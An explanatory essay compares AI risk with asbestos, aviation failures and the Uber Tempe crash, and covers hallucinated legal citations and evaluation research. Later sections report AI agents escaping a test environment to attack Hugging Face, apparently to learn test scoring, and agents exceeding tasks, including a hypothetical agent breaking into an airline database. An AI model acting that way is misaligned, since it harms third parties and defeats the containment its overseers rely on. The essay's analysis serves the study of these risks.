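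By October 2026 developers had made promises along these lines, but few were binding. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems to show that their systems comply before selling them, though many makers will be allowed to assess their own. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

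### What an auditor would check against

Aviation has detailed standards, developed over decades and often after accidents, so an inspector can check whether an aircraft meets a particular rule. Barkett and colleagues accept that AI has no equally mature standards. An AI auditor may therefore have less to check, and a company could pass an audit by following a weak policy that it wrote for itself.

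This is a serious difficulty, but an audit could still expose a false claim or a broken promise, even where nobody agrees on how safe a model should be. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare a developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice, and choose some of the tests themselves. An audit would be much less useful for deciding whether an honest company's precautions were sufficient.

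Agreed standards did not protect the MAX's passengers either. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA each reviewed how MCAS had been approved and concluded that Boeing had broken no rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as proof that the rules were at fault. The standards allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond in time, so an auditor who only checked compliance would have approved the aircraft.

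Companies make a similar assumption when they rely on a driver or a clerk to catch an AI system's mistakes. An auditor can test that assumption, even without an industry standard, by introducing an unannounced fault, leaving the usual alarms and distractions in place, and measuring how long people take to notice.

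## Asbestos: harm that appeared decades after installation

Investigators identified MCAS's role in the 737 MAX crashes within months, because flight recorders had stored the sensor readings and only minutes separated the fault from the crash. The harm from asbestos, a group of natural mineral fibres, usually appeared decades after people breathed in the dust. By then many of them had changed jobs or retired, and builders had put the material into homes, schools and offices around the world.

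Asbestos was a very good product. Merewether and Price (1930), in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs*, explain that its long, flexible fibres can be spun and woven, resist heat and acids, and insulate against heat and electricity. Manufacturers used it in brake linings, roof tiles and pipe insulation. Builders also installed boards containing brown asbestos for fire protection. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), these boards seem to be a key reason why former building workers have a high risk of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen.

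*Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026) estimates that asbestos still kills around 5,000 people a year in Great Britain. Mesothelioma killed 2,146 people there in 2024, and lung cancer caused by asbestos probably killed about as many. The World Health Organization's *Asbestos* (2024) estimates, based on figures for 2016, that exposure at work causes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide.

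### How the fibres cause disease

Asbestos can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Merewether and Price describe how scar tissue grows between the lung's air cells wherever the dust settles. As new scar tissue forms, the older tissue contracts and gradually constricts the lung. Workers feel nothing at first because healthy lungs have a large reserve of capacity. They become unusually short of breath only when the scarring has used up this reserve, and the disease then progresses faster.

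Asbestos fibres can also cause cancer. The body cannot break down or remove the most persistent ones, and the immune cells that try to engulf them keep the surrounding tissue inflamed. Over many years this inflammation can damage the DNA of nearby cells, though researchers have not established every step of the process. Mesothelioma, one of these cancers, typically appears at least 30 years after the first exposure and often kills within a year of the first symptoms.

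A long delay between exposure and death means that most of the damage has already happened when the first deaths occur. Suppose a country starts using asbestos in 1950, exposes the same number of people every year, and each resulting cancer kills exactly 35 years after exposure. The first deaths come in 1985. Even if the government bans asbestos that day, people will keep dying at the same rate until 2020.

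The delay between exposure and death varies, but mesothelioma deaths in Britain kept rising after it banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999. *Mesothelioma mortality statistics by geographical area for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) lists 16,378 deaths from 1995 to 2004, 23,176 from 2005 to 2014 and 24,105 from 2015 to 2024. Annual deaths have only recently begun to fall.

### What the factory inspectors found

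Montague Murray, a London doctor, treated an asbestos worker who died of scarred lungs in 1900. But a government survey in 1910 and 1911 found no sign of a serious hazard, and animal experiments in 1912 produced only mild scarring. In 1928 another worker's illness prompted a full investigation by Edward Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and Charles Price, an engineering inspector. They examined 363 people who worked in nearly pure asbestos dust.

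| Years employed | Workers examined | With scarred lungs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

The disease was easy to miss because few people stayed in the industry for long. Of 775 workers in several factories, 483 had been there for less than five years and only 41 for 15 years or more. A doctor who examined a random group would mostly have seen people who had not yet had time to fall ill. Merewether and Price chose long-serving workers, and estimated that scarring affected slightly less than one in eight of the whole workforce. Their figures may still be too low, since all but one of the people they examined were well enough to be at work.

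Merewether and Price also found that asbestosis took longer to develop where there was less dust. Spinners reached a high rate of the disease after about 15 years, compared with about five in dustier jobs. The pair concluded that controlling the dust would first delay the disease and eventually almost eliminate it. Their conclusion was sound for asbestosis, which usually requires heavy exposure, but they were not studying cancer, and mesothelioma can follow much lighter exposure.

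The epidemiologist David Ozonoff notes that the 1930 report also warned of danger wherever work released asbestos dust, including in shipbuilding and insulation. Britain introduced rules on dust and medical examinations within a year, but these mainly protected people who made asbestos products and did little for the much larger number who later cut and fitted them.

### From scarred lungs to cancer

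In 1955 the British epidemiologist Richard Doll studied 113 men who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Eleven had died of lung cancer, where he would have expected about one. In 1960 Christopher Wagner and two colleagues in South Africa described 33 cases of mesothelioma, nearly all in people who had worked or lived near asbestos mines. Some had been exposed only as children.

Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, then showed that people who used asbestos products were in danger too. In 1964 he and his colleagues reported on 632 insulation workers, 45 of whom had died of cancer of the lung or its lining. At the general population's death rates, six or seven such deaths would have been expected. The workers moved between many employers, so no single company would have seen the pattern in its own records. Selikoff found it by using their union's membership lists.

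Mesothelioma was easier for researchers to link to asbestos because it is rare and nearly always caused by asbestos. Lung cancer is common and looks much the same whatever its cause, so researchers can estimate how many cases are due to asbestos but usually cannot tell which ones. They attribute more than 2,000 lung cancer deaths a year in Great Britain to asbestos, though the figure is uncertain. Yet in 2024 the state's industrial injuries scheme recognised only 85 new cases of asbestos-related lung cancer.

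### What was unknown and what companies withheld

Before about 1960, nobody had good evidence that fairly light exposure to asbestos could cause mesothelioma decades later. But the danger of asbestosis was public knowledge from 1930, though some manufacturers tried to keep it quiet. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of the American company Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at its competitor Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The letter became public in the 1970s through lawsuits.

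In 1936 a group of American companies agreed to pay for animal experiments on condition that they controlled publication. The laboratory's director found tumours in many of the mice, but the report that appeared in 1951, after his death, did not mention the tumours. In 1949 a Johns-Manville doctor advised against telling workers about early scarring on their X-rays as long as they were not disabled.

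The late discovery of mesothelioma is a reason to keep looking for harm long after a product seems safe. Companies also concealed what they found, which is a reason to fund independent researchers and to require companies to disclose their findings. Most of Britain's exposure took place between 1950 and 1980, after the 1930 report, so people could have known about the risk of asbestosis and, in part, the risk of cancer.

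Someone who compares AI with asbestos should say whether they mean that AI may have harms nobody knows about yet or that AI companies are hiding harms they know about. The first can be true even if the companies have done nothing wrong. The second, which likens the companies to Johns-Manville, requires evidence that they found a harm and hid it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described a more general version of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

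Asbestos fits the dilemma only in part. In 1930 about 2,200 people in Britain worked in nearly pure asbestos dust, and most of the buildings that would later contain asbestos had not been built. People already knew about one serious harm while change was still fairly easy, but they controlled it in some factories and let asbestos use expand elsewhere. The dilemma explains mesothelioma better, because the evidence linking it to asbestos came when industry and construction already relied on the material.

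Countries were slow to ban asbestos. According to IISD's *Asbestos*, a guest article by an advocacy group, Iceland was the first to prohibit all uses, in 1983. The United States tried to ban most uses in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later. In 2024 the US government banned white asbestos, the only type that companies still imported. The WHO counts more than 50 member states with bans, but some countries still use asbestos. Even where it is illegal, people who repair or demolish older buildings can release fibres from asbestos installed decades ago.

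Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply if they prove harmful, and not depending heavily on any one of them. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

### Zittrain on asbestos and intellectual debt

Nielsen lists asbestos with DDT and leaded petrol, and is interested in hazards hidden in nature. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, uses asbestos to explain what can happen when a useful technology spreads without much notice. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), which he directed, quotes him as saying that machine learning is "all over the place, even though at no point did you explicitly install it". He added that it might have hidden harmful effects that people discover too late to remove it all. In The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023) he called AI "extremely useful", which matters to the comparison because a useless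 product would not have spread so widely.

In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2019) uses the title phrase for what people accumulate when they rely on answers that work but don't know why they work. The term comes from "technical debt", the later work created by quick fixes to software. In a longer version, Zittrain (2022) gives the example of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. Doctors prescribe it although nobody knows how it works, as was long true of aspirin. Zittrain accepts that such debts are often worth taking on, but thinks machine learning will create them in many more fields.

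Relying on an unexplained answer is risky in unusual situations. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image software identified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Someone who does not know how the software recognises cats cannot easily predict which pictures it will misidentify.

Zittrain also worries about systems that affect each other in ways nobody planned. In 2011 a biologist found a used book on Amazon for $1.7 million. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times a competitor's, and the competitor's program set its price at 1.27059 times the first seller's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, so a starting price of $50 would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds. Both rules were simple, and each made sense for its seller. With thousands of interacting models, it could be much harder to find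 the cause of a bad result or decide who should fix it.

People understood why asbestos protected against fire, since the mineral does not burn, so it was not a case of intellectual debt. They did not understand its effect on the lungs. The stronger similarity is that people may build machine learning into larger systems, forget it is there, and dismiss the staff who could have checked its answers. Widespread use made the harm from asbestos much larger, but the fibres caused it. By Bartha's test, the comparison therefore supports only a conditional conclusion, that if AI has a hidden flaw, correcting it could be expensive.

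Zittrain proposes a "balance sheet" of the places where society relies on unexplained answers. Companies whose systems are in wide public use would deposit their data and algorithms where academics could examine them. In Britain, whoever is responsible for a workplace building must already keep a similar record of where it contains asbestos.

### Doctorow on AI in the walls

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow also compares AI to asbestos, but he expects companies to replace workers with systems that do the job badly, whereas Zittrain worries about systems that work so well that people stop checking them. Go Make Things' *AI is the asbestos of the web* quotes Doctorow's September 2025 version, in which he predicts that the investment bubble will burst, companies will shut down their most expensive models, and nobody will be left to do the work. He writes that "our descendants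 will be digging it out for generations".

Doctorow's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (Pluralistic, 2026) compares software written by AI to asbestos. Code that works today may fail when the systems around it change, and someone has to understand it well enough to repair it. Some programs that could not locate a phone reported the centre of the area where it might be. This was harmless when the area was small, but when programs used the centre of the United States as a default, angry people turned up at a house in Kansas looking for their stolen phones. Doctorow thinks AI will produce huge numbers of such faults and create jobs in "digital asbestos removal".

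Human programmers introduced the Kansas fault, so the hazard is not specific to AI. He argues that AI produces code faster than anyone can review it, which is plausible where managers demand speed. He makes exceptions for code that runs once in isolation and for experienced programmers who choose to use AI and have time to check the results. His claim that AI cannot take the surrounding systems into account is weaker, because coding agents can already search a company's other code and run its tests.

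His two versions also differ in how closely they resemble asbestos. Badly understood code is the closer match, because it stays in place and can work for years before it fails. An owner can remove a model by switching it off, although the missing staff may be hard to replace.

### Slow harms from AI

Some AI failures are easy to trace, such as when an agent deletes the wrong files and leaves a log of its commands. The asbestos comparison is more useful for harms where each case looks ordinary, as when a lung cancer might have come from smoking rather than asbestos. The examples below are the author's own.

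| Possible harm | What one case looks like | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors lose skills they no longer practise | A missed growth | Detection rates before and after they start using AI |
| A lender's model is unfair to one group | A refused loan | A comparison of similar applicants |
| Nobody understands generated code | A software fault | Failure rates for code written in different ways |

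There is some evidence for the first. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland where doctors had started using AI to help them spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, but still did some examinations without it. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent.

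If this reflects a loss of skill, the harm would be slow and hard to trace. An adenoma usually takes years to become cancer, and most never do. A patient whose doctor missed one could not tell whether AI had contributed. The researchers saw a change only because they compared detection rates across many patients, much as Merewether and Price found scarring in people who were still at work.

The study does not prove that AI caused the decline, because it compared two periods and something else, such as the doctors' workload, may have changed between them. It also covered only a few months. Other trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas while using AI, so patients may benefit overall as long as the software is available.

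### Is software cheaper to remove than insulation?

AI software can be much easier to remove than asbestos. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for every user at once, while workers have to remove asbestos building by building without breathing it in. Switching off a model may also end the harm immediately, whereas inhaled asbestos fibres can stay in the lungs. But if people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot delete their copies.

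The expensive part is replacing what the software did. Zittrain points out that banks still process trillions of dollars with programs in COBOL, a language from the 1960s, because so many newer systems depend on them. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid hundreds of millions of dollars to replace its old core system. Software also needs maintenance if it stays in use, because the systems around it change, whereas owners can often leave undamaged asbestos safely in place.

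How difficult it is to remove AI therefore depends largely on whether its users keep an alternative. The Polish study suggests that a hospital could do so inexpensively by having its doctors regularly perform some colonoscopies without AI. The doctors would keep practising the skill they would need if the software failed, and the hospital could see within months whether their detection rate was falling.

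## How AI systems have surprised the people who use them

Harm from asbestos took decades to appear, but some failures of AI systems have been discovered within weeks. Lawyers have cited court cases that do not exist, a self-driving test car has killed a pedestrian, and AI agents have broken out of a test and attacked a real company. In all three, people trusted the system, or a safeguard around it, to behave in a way it did not.

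### Court cases that never existed

In 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury had limited access to federal precedents, so they asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for some. Their brief cited at least six decisions that no court had issued and included invented quotations. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* stood by the citations when the court questioned them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, partly for citing the fake cases and partly for defending them.

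Language models can invent legal citations, which researchers call hallucinations. A legal citation has a fixed form: the names of two parties, a volume, a page, a court and a year. A model learns this form from a vast number of real citations and then produces a likely combination of names and numbers, which may not belong to any case. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin points out that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell a real citation from a fake one is to look it up. Before chatbots, a detailed citation was fairly good evidence that someone had found the case, because inventing one took deliberate fraud.

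Simon Willison hoped that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" other lawyers. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, called that hope naive. Charlotin's database has grown quickly since, as he, eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the legal software company Vaquill AI and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, have recorded:

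| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
| December 2025 | 690 |
| May 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 2026 | 2,334 |

The total can only rise, so it is a poor measure of whether the problem is getting worse. The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. However, some of the fall may disappear as he finds more cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, about 944 of the 2,334 cases are from before 2026, yet the database listed only 690 in mid-December 2025. He must have found many of the older cases months late, and he will probably find many recent ones late too.

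The database also can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fake cases, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Many of the people who made these mistakes were not lawyers. In October 2026, Vaquill AI counted 885 people representing themselves among the 1,492 American entries, and 587 entries that involved a lawyer.

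### Checking AI with more AI

Some lawyers used AI to check their work. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in which 14 of the 60 decisions cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After he filed more fake citations despite a warning, the judge ruled against his client by default and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000. In Louisiana, a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft, and the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them. He filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented.

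People may also use AI output without choosing to. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a British prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to the report, which is quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Judges have also cited nonexistent cases. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order by a Mississippi judge, whose clerk had used an AI tool for the draft. An American appeals court took the case away from the judge because the order contained a nonexistent decision, invented passages of a law and statements by fictitious people.

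Software made for lawyers reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. Many legal research tools retrieve real documents and have a model write an answer based on them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that such tools still hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of answers. A hallucinated answer can cite a real case that does not support its claim, which is harder to notice than a fake case because a reader who looks up the citation will find it.

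### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software interpreted the sensor data.

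| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
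| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as newly detected. A single position does not show which way something is moving, so the software kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was crossing. Engineers had also not designed it to anticipate pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had classified her as a pedestrian throughout, but it never classified her as one. The crash required both the unstable classification and the failure to anticipate jaywalkers, although people often mention only the second.

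When the software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, giving the software time to confirm the danger or the operator time to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the wait began. By the end of that second, hard braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the crash, and the engineers had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. It planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

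### The operator as the last protection

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle such emergencies. Her phone was streaming a video, and she had spent about a third of the time on the road looking down toward where she kept it. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react in time to prevent the crash.

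The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Uber test car's crash, but noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation. They get worse at it as the automation improves, because they see it fail less often. Uber's test cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times. The company had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

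Uber had also removed two other protections. Volvo's emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off during tests because its radar might interfere with the radar Uber had added. A British research centre later recreated the situation with a standard Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car.

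Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, use the crash to argue that AI researchers pay too much attention to technical faults. They write that everyone expected a test car to make mistakes, and that the serious failure was in the precautions around it. They go slightly too far in giving Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause, since the NTSB put the operator first and named the safety culture as the source of the contributing factors. Still, the NTSB's findings largely support their argument.

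The technical faults were not hard to correct. Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions and allowed for people crossing anywhere. Uber also began leaving Volvo's braking system on. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

### Agents that went beyond their task

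An AI agent can act on its own errors, whereas a chatbot's invented legal case does no harm until someone files it in court. Schneier and Raghavan, in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, attribute this difference to the "harness", the ordinary code around a model that controls its tools and how long it keeps working. In a harmless example they give from July 2026 or shortly before, Willison asked an agent to find the cause of a stray scroll bar on a web page. The agent found the cause, but along the way it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot software and set up a local web server, none of which he had requested.

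The attack on Hugging Face that month was far more serious. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and it had deliberately switched off the safeguards that its released models have. It relied on the test environment to contain the agents, but the environment failed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

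OpenAI did not at first notice the attack, which its technical report dates to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI contained the agents and later paused part of its training for two weeks.

An article in The Register in July warned against drawing large conclusions from the attack. It quoted the security researcher Renato Marinho, who stressed that OpenAI had deliberately removed the models' safeguards. That is a good reason not to infer that a released chatbot would behave the same way. But the missing safeguards explain only why the agents were willing to attack something. OpenAI had meant them to attack targets inside the test and had not expected them to reach a real company.

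### Why people misjudge where a model will fail

People usually judge what someone can do from a few examples. If a new accountant solves a difficult tax problem, her employer can safely assume she can add a column of figures, because people learn addition first. Language models do not learn in that order, so the same assumption about a model may be wrong.

In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed participants a question that a person or an AI model had answered correctly or incorrectly, and asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. They collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks. Participants predicted other people's answers fairly well but did much worse with models. The researchers also found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 can do worse than a simpler one on the questions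 people choose to give it.

An invented example shows how a more capable model can be the worse choice. Suppose a user has 100 questions and two models to choose from. The first can answer 60 of the questions, and the user can mostly tell which ones those are. The second can answer 90, which impresses the user enough to ask it all 100. Each correct answer is worth 1 point.

| | Predictable model | More capable model |
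|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 60 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 57 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 3 | 10 |
| Score if a mistake costs 1 point | 54 | 80 |
| Score if a mistake costs 10 points | 27 | −10 |

The stronger model is clearly the better choice when mistakes have minor consequences, but when they have serious ones, the user would have done better with the weaker model. The user would have done even better with the stronger model and a way to know which ten answers to distrust.

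In a 2024 study in Nature, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested several generations of language models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, and compared the results with how difficult people found each question. The newer models were more accurate overall, and like people they made more mistakes on harder questions. But the researchers found no level of difficulty, even the lowest, at which users could rely on a model completely. When the newer models could not answer a question, they tended to give a plausible wrong answer, while older models had often avoided the question. People who checked the answers accepted about 10 to 40 percent of the wrong ones as correct.

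Both experiments used models that companies have since replaced, so their results are best read as history. But they also found that users decide what to delegate and what to check based on expectations formed from dealing with people, a problem that could outlast those models.

### Do AI mistakes cluster?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argued in January 2025 that AI mistakes are distributed differently from human ones. People's mistakes tend to cluster in subjects they don't know well, and they often know which subjects those are. Someone who is bad at calculus will probably make several mistakes in it, and may well admit to being bad at it. Schneier and Sanders argued that a model's mistakes are scattered across subjects, so it might answer a calculus question correctly and then claim that cabbages eat goats. They added that a model is just as confident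 when it is wrong.

People have designed their checks for human mistakes, and those checks can miss mistakes that follow a different pattern. Suppose an assistant fills in 100 entries and gets five wrong. If all five are among the ten hardest, a supervisor who checks those ten will find every mistake. If the five are scattered at random, checking any ten will miss all five 58 percent of the time.

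Zhou and colleagues found more errors on difficult questions, so the mistakes cluster to some extent, and the claim that they are scattered is too strong as a general rule. The weaker claim that a supervisor can't safely skip the easy entries is better supported.

Mary Cummings, an engineer who advised the US road safety regulator, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that developers cannot foresee every way a trained system might fail. By May 2022 the regulator had received 758 complaints about certain Teslas braking suddenly for no visible reason. In March 2023 a driverless car made by the company Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus. The car's software had estimated where the bus ended from the length of an ordinary bus, and discarded readings from a laser sensor that had located it correctly. Experts had thought such a crash nearly impossible,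 but Cruise could explain it afterwards.

### What newer models changed

In 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that models guess because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model that is 20 percent sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer cost one point, guessing would lose 0.6 points on average, and the model would score better by saying that it did not know.

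OpenAI reported that on a quiz of obscure facts, its model o4-mini declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. The older model scores higher if only correct answers are counted, although it was wrong almost three times as often. The newer model's greater readiness to decline partly reverses the trend that Zhou and colleagues had found, and may help explain why fewer fake citations reached the courts in 2026.

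Users' own judgement has not necessarily improved. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers predicted that AI would make them 24 percent faster. They took 19 percent longer with it, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. METR reported in early 2026 that newer tools probably did speed programmers up, but it had trouble measuring this because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. The 2025 result is therefore out of date as a measure of the tools, but it is still good evidence that people can use a system for hours and misjudge how well it is working.

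Better models can also make people less careful, as the NTSB warned about automation in general. Suppose an assistant makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers and its user catches 95 percent of them, so 5 get through. A new version makes only 10 mistakes, but the user has come to trust it and catches only 40 percent, so 6 get through. These numbers are invented, and in practice a tenfold improvement will often outweigh the loss of attention. But the number of mistakes that reach a court or a patient depends on how many the model makes and how many its users catch.

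### Measuring how far an agent strays

Schneier and Raghavan start from the premise that no request can list every condition. For example, someone who asks a friend for coffee does not add that it must not come from a stranger's cup. They want researchers to measure how far an agent's actions differ from what the user asked for. They call this measure the Genie coefficient, after the spirit that grants wishes too literally and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.

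An AI agent can act against its user's wishes in two ways. It may misread the request, as the god Dionysus did when he let King Midas turn even his food to gold. For example, an agent asked to do something about spam calls might change the user's phone number. Or it may do what the user wanted but cause damage along the way, like the golem of Jewish legend. An agent asked to book a seat on a full flight might break into the airline's database. Neither category includes plain errors, such as fetching the wrong quarter's figures, or cases in which an outsider tricks the agent.

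A test for this would contain tempting shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject, and some tasks that no agent could complete honestly. Human judges would decide what a reasonable person would have understood. Schneier and Raghavan would weight each departure from that understanding by the harm it could do, so an agent that makes ten $5 mistakes would score better than one that makes a single $10,000 mistake. They would also count stalling and refusing against an agent, because an agent that did nothing would otherwise get a perfect score. They would run the same model in harnesses that allow it different amounts of freedom, to find out which limits work.

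They have not yet given a formula or any results. One reader objected that the test could itself be dangerous, since it gives an agent real tools and tempts it to misuse them in a supposedly closed copy of a real system. OpenAI's environment was supposed to be closed too. A model may also recognise the test and behave differently in it.

A second reader rejected the suggestion that the AI, not its user, is at fault when it violates the reasonable meaning of an instruction. He argued that people who knowingly use an unreliable tool are responsible for what it does. Courts have so far agreed with this view in cases of fake citations, which a lawyer can easily check before filing. His argument is weaker when an AI agent acts before its user can check anything.

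### A question that nobody asks

The measure would miss an agent that does exactly what its user meant but produces results the user would have rejected. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, described such a case in 2020 in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. A man asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works, and he publishes it. He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, and the model, which would have told him if asked, does not mention it.

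Wentworth concludes from this that restricting an AI to actions people can undo is not enough, because nobody can take back a published design. Wentworth also concludes that an AI is not safe just because it is a tool that only answers questions. A table saw is safe if its operator uses it safely, which is usually good enough because everyone can see what the blade does. But Wentworth argues that people will want powerful AI for problems too complicated for them to understand, whose dangers they are least likely to know about.

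He would rather have designers deal with a hazard once than leave it to every user. Some table saws, for example, stop automatically when the blade touches skin. Suppose each use of an AI system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone overlooks a serious danger. Over 100,000 uses, the chance that this happens at least once is more than 99.99 percent.

One commenter on the essay replied that the chance need not stay the same. Accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and if the risk keeps shrinking fast enough, the total number of accidents stays limited. However, a bomb that anyone can build might leave little opportunity to learn. Another commenter doubted the example because a builder needs not only a design but also materials and a huge amount of electricity, which the authorities might notice.

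A third suggestion was that the system should check whether users understand the consequences before it helps them. Chatbots already give many unrequested warnings. These warnings help if the model detects the danger and the user takes them seriously, but Wentworth's user would have needed only one sentence.

### Which failures have an engineering counterpart

The Tempe crash matches the older cases closely. Uber's engineers wrote the rules that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and delayed braking, much as a programmer wrote the routines in the Therac-25. Like AECL, Uber removed a working protection that its own software did not fully replace. Like Boeing, it assumed that a person would respond correctly within seconds. Only the unstable classification was specific to AI, and the car could have handled that if its other protections had worked.

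The Hugging Face attack resembles earlier engineering failures in one respect, because OpenAI switched off some protections and depended on the one that remained. But unlike an O-ring or a radiation beam, AI agents can search for a way past a barrier. Engineers can estimate how often a barrier will fail by chance, but that estimate is of little use against agents that try many approaches and share what they learn.

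The failure to catch AI's fake citations has a precedent in older machines. A lawyer who has AI review AI's work makes the same mistake as engineers who give a rocket two identical navigation units, because the second can fail in the same way as the first. But none of the older machines produced convincing evidence of something that did not exist. The closest case is the Therac-25, which falsely reported an underdose, but that error came from an overloaded sensor.

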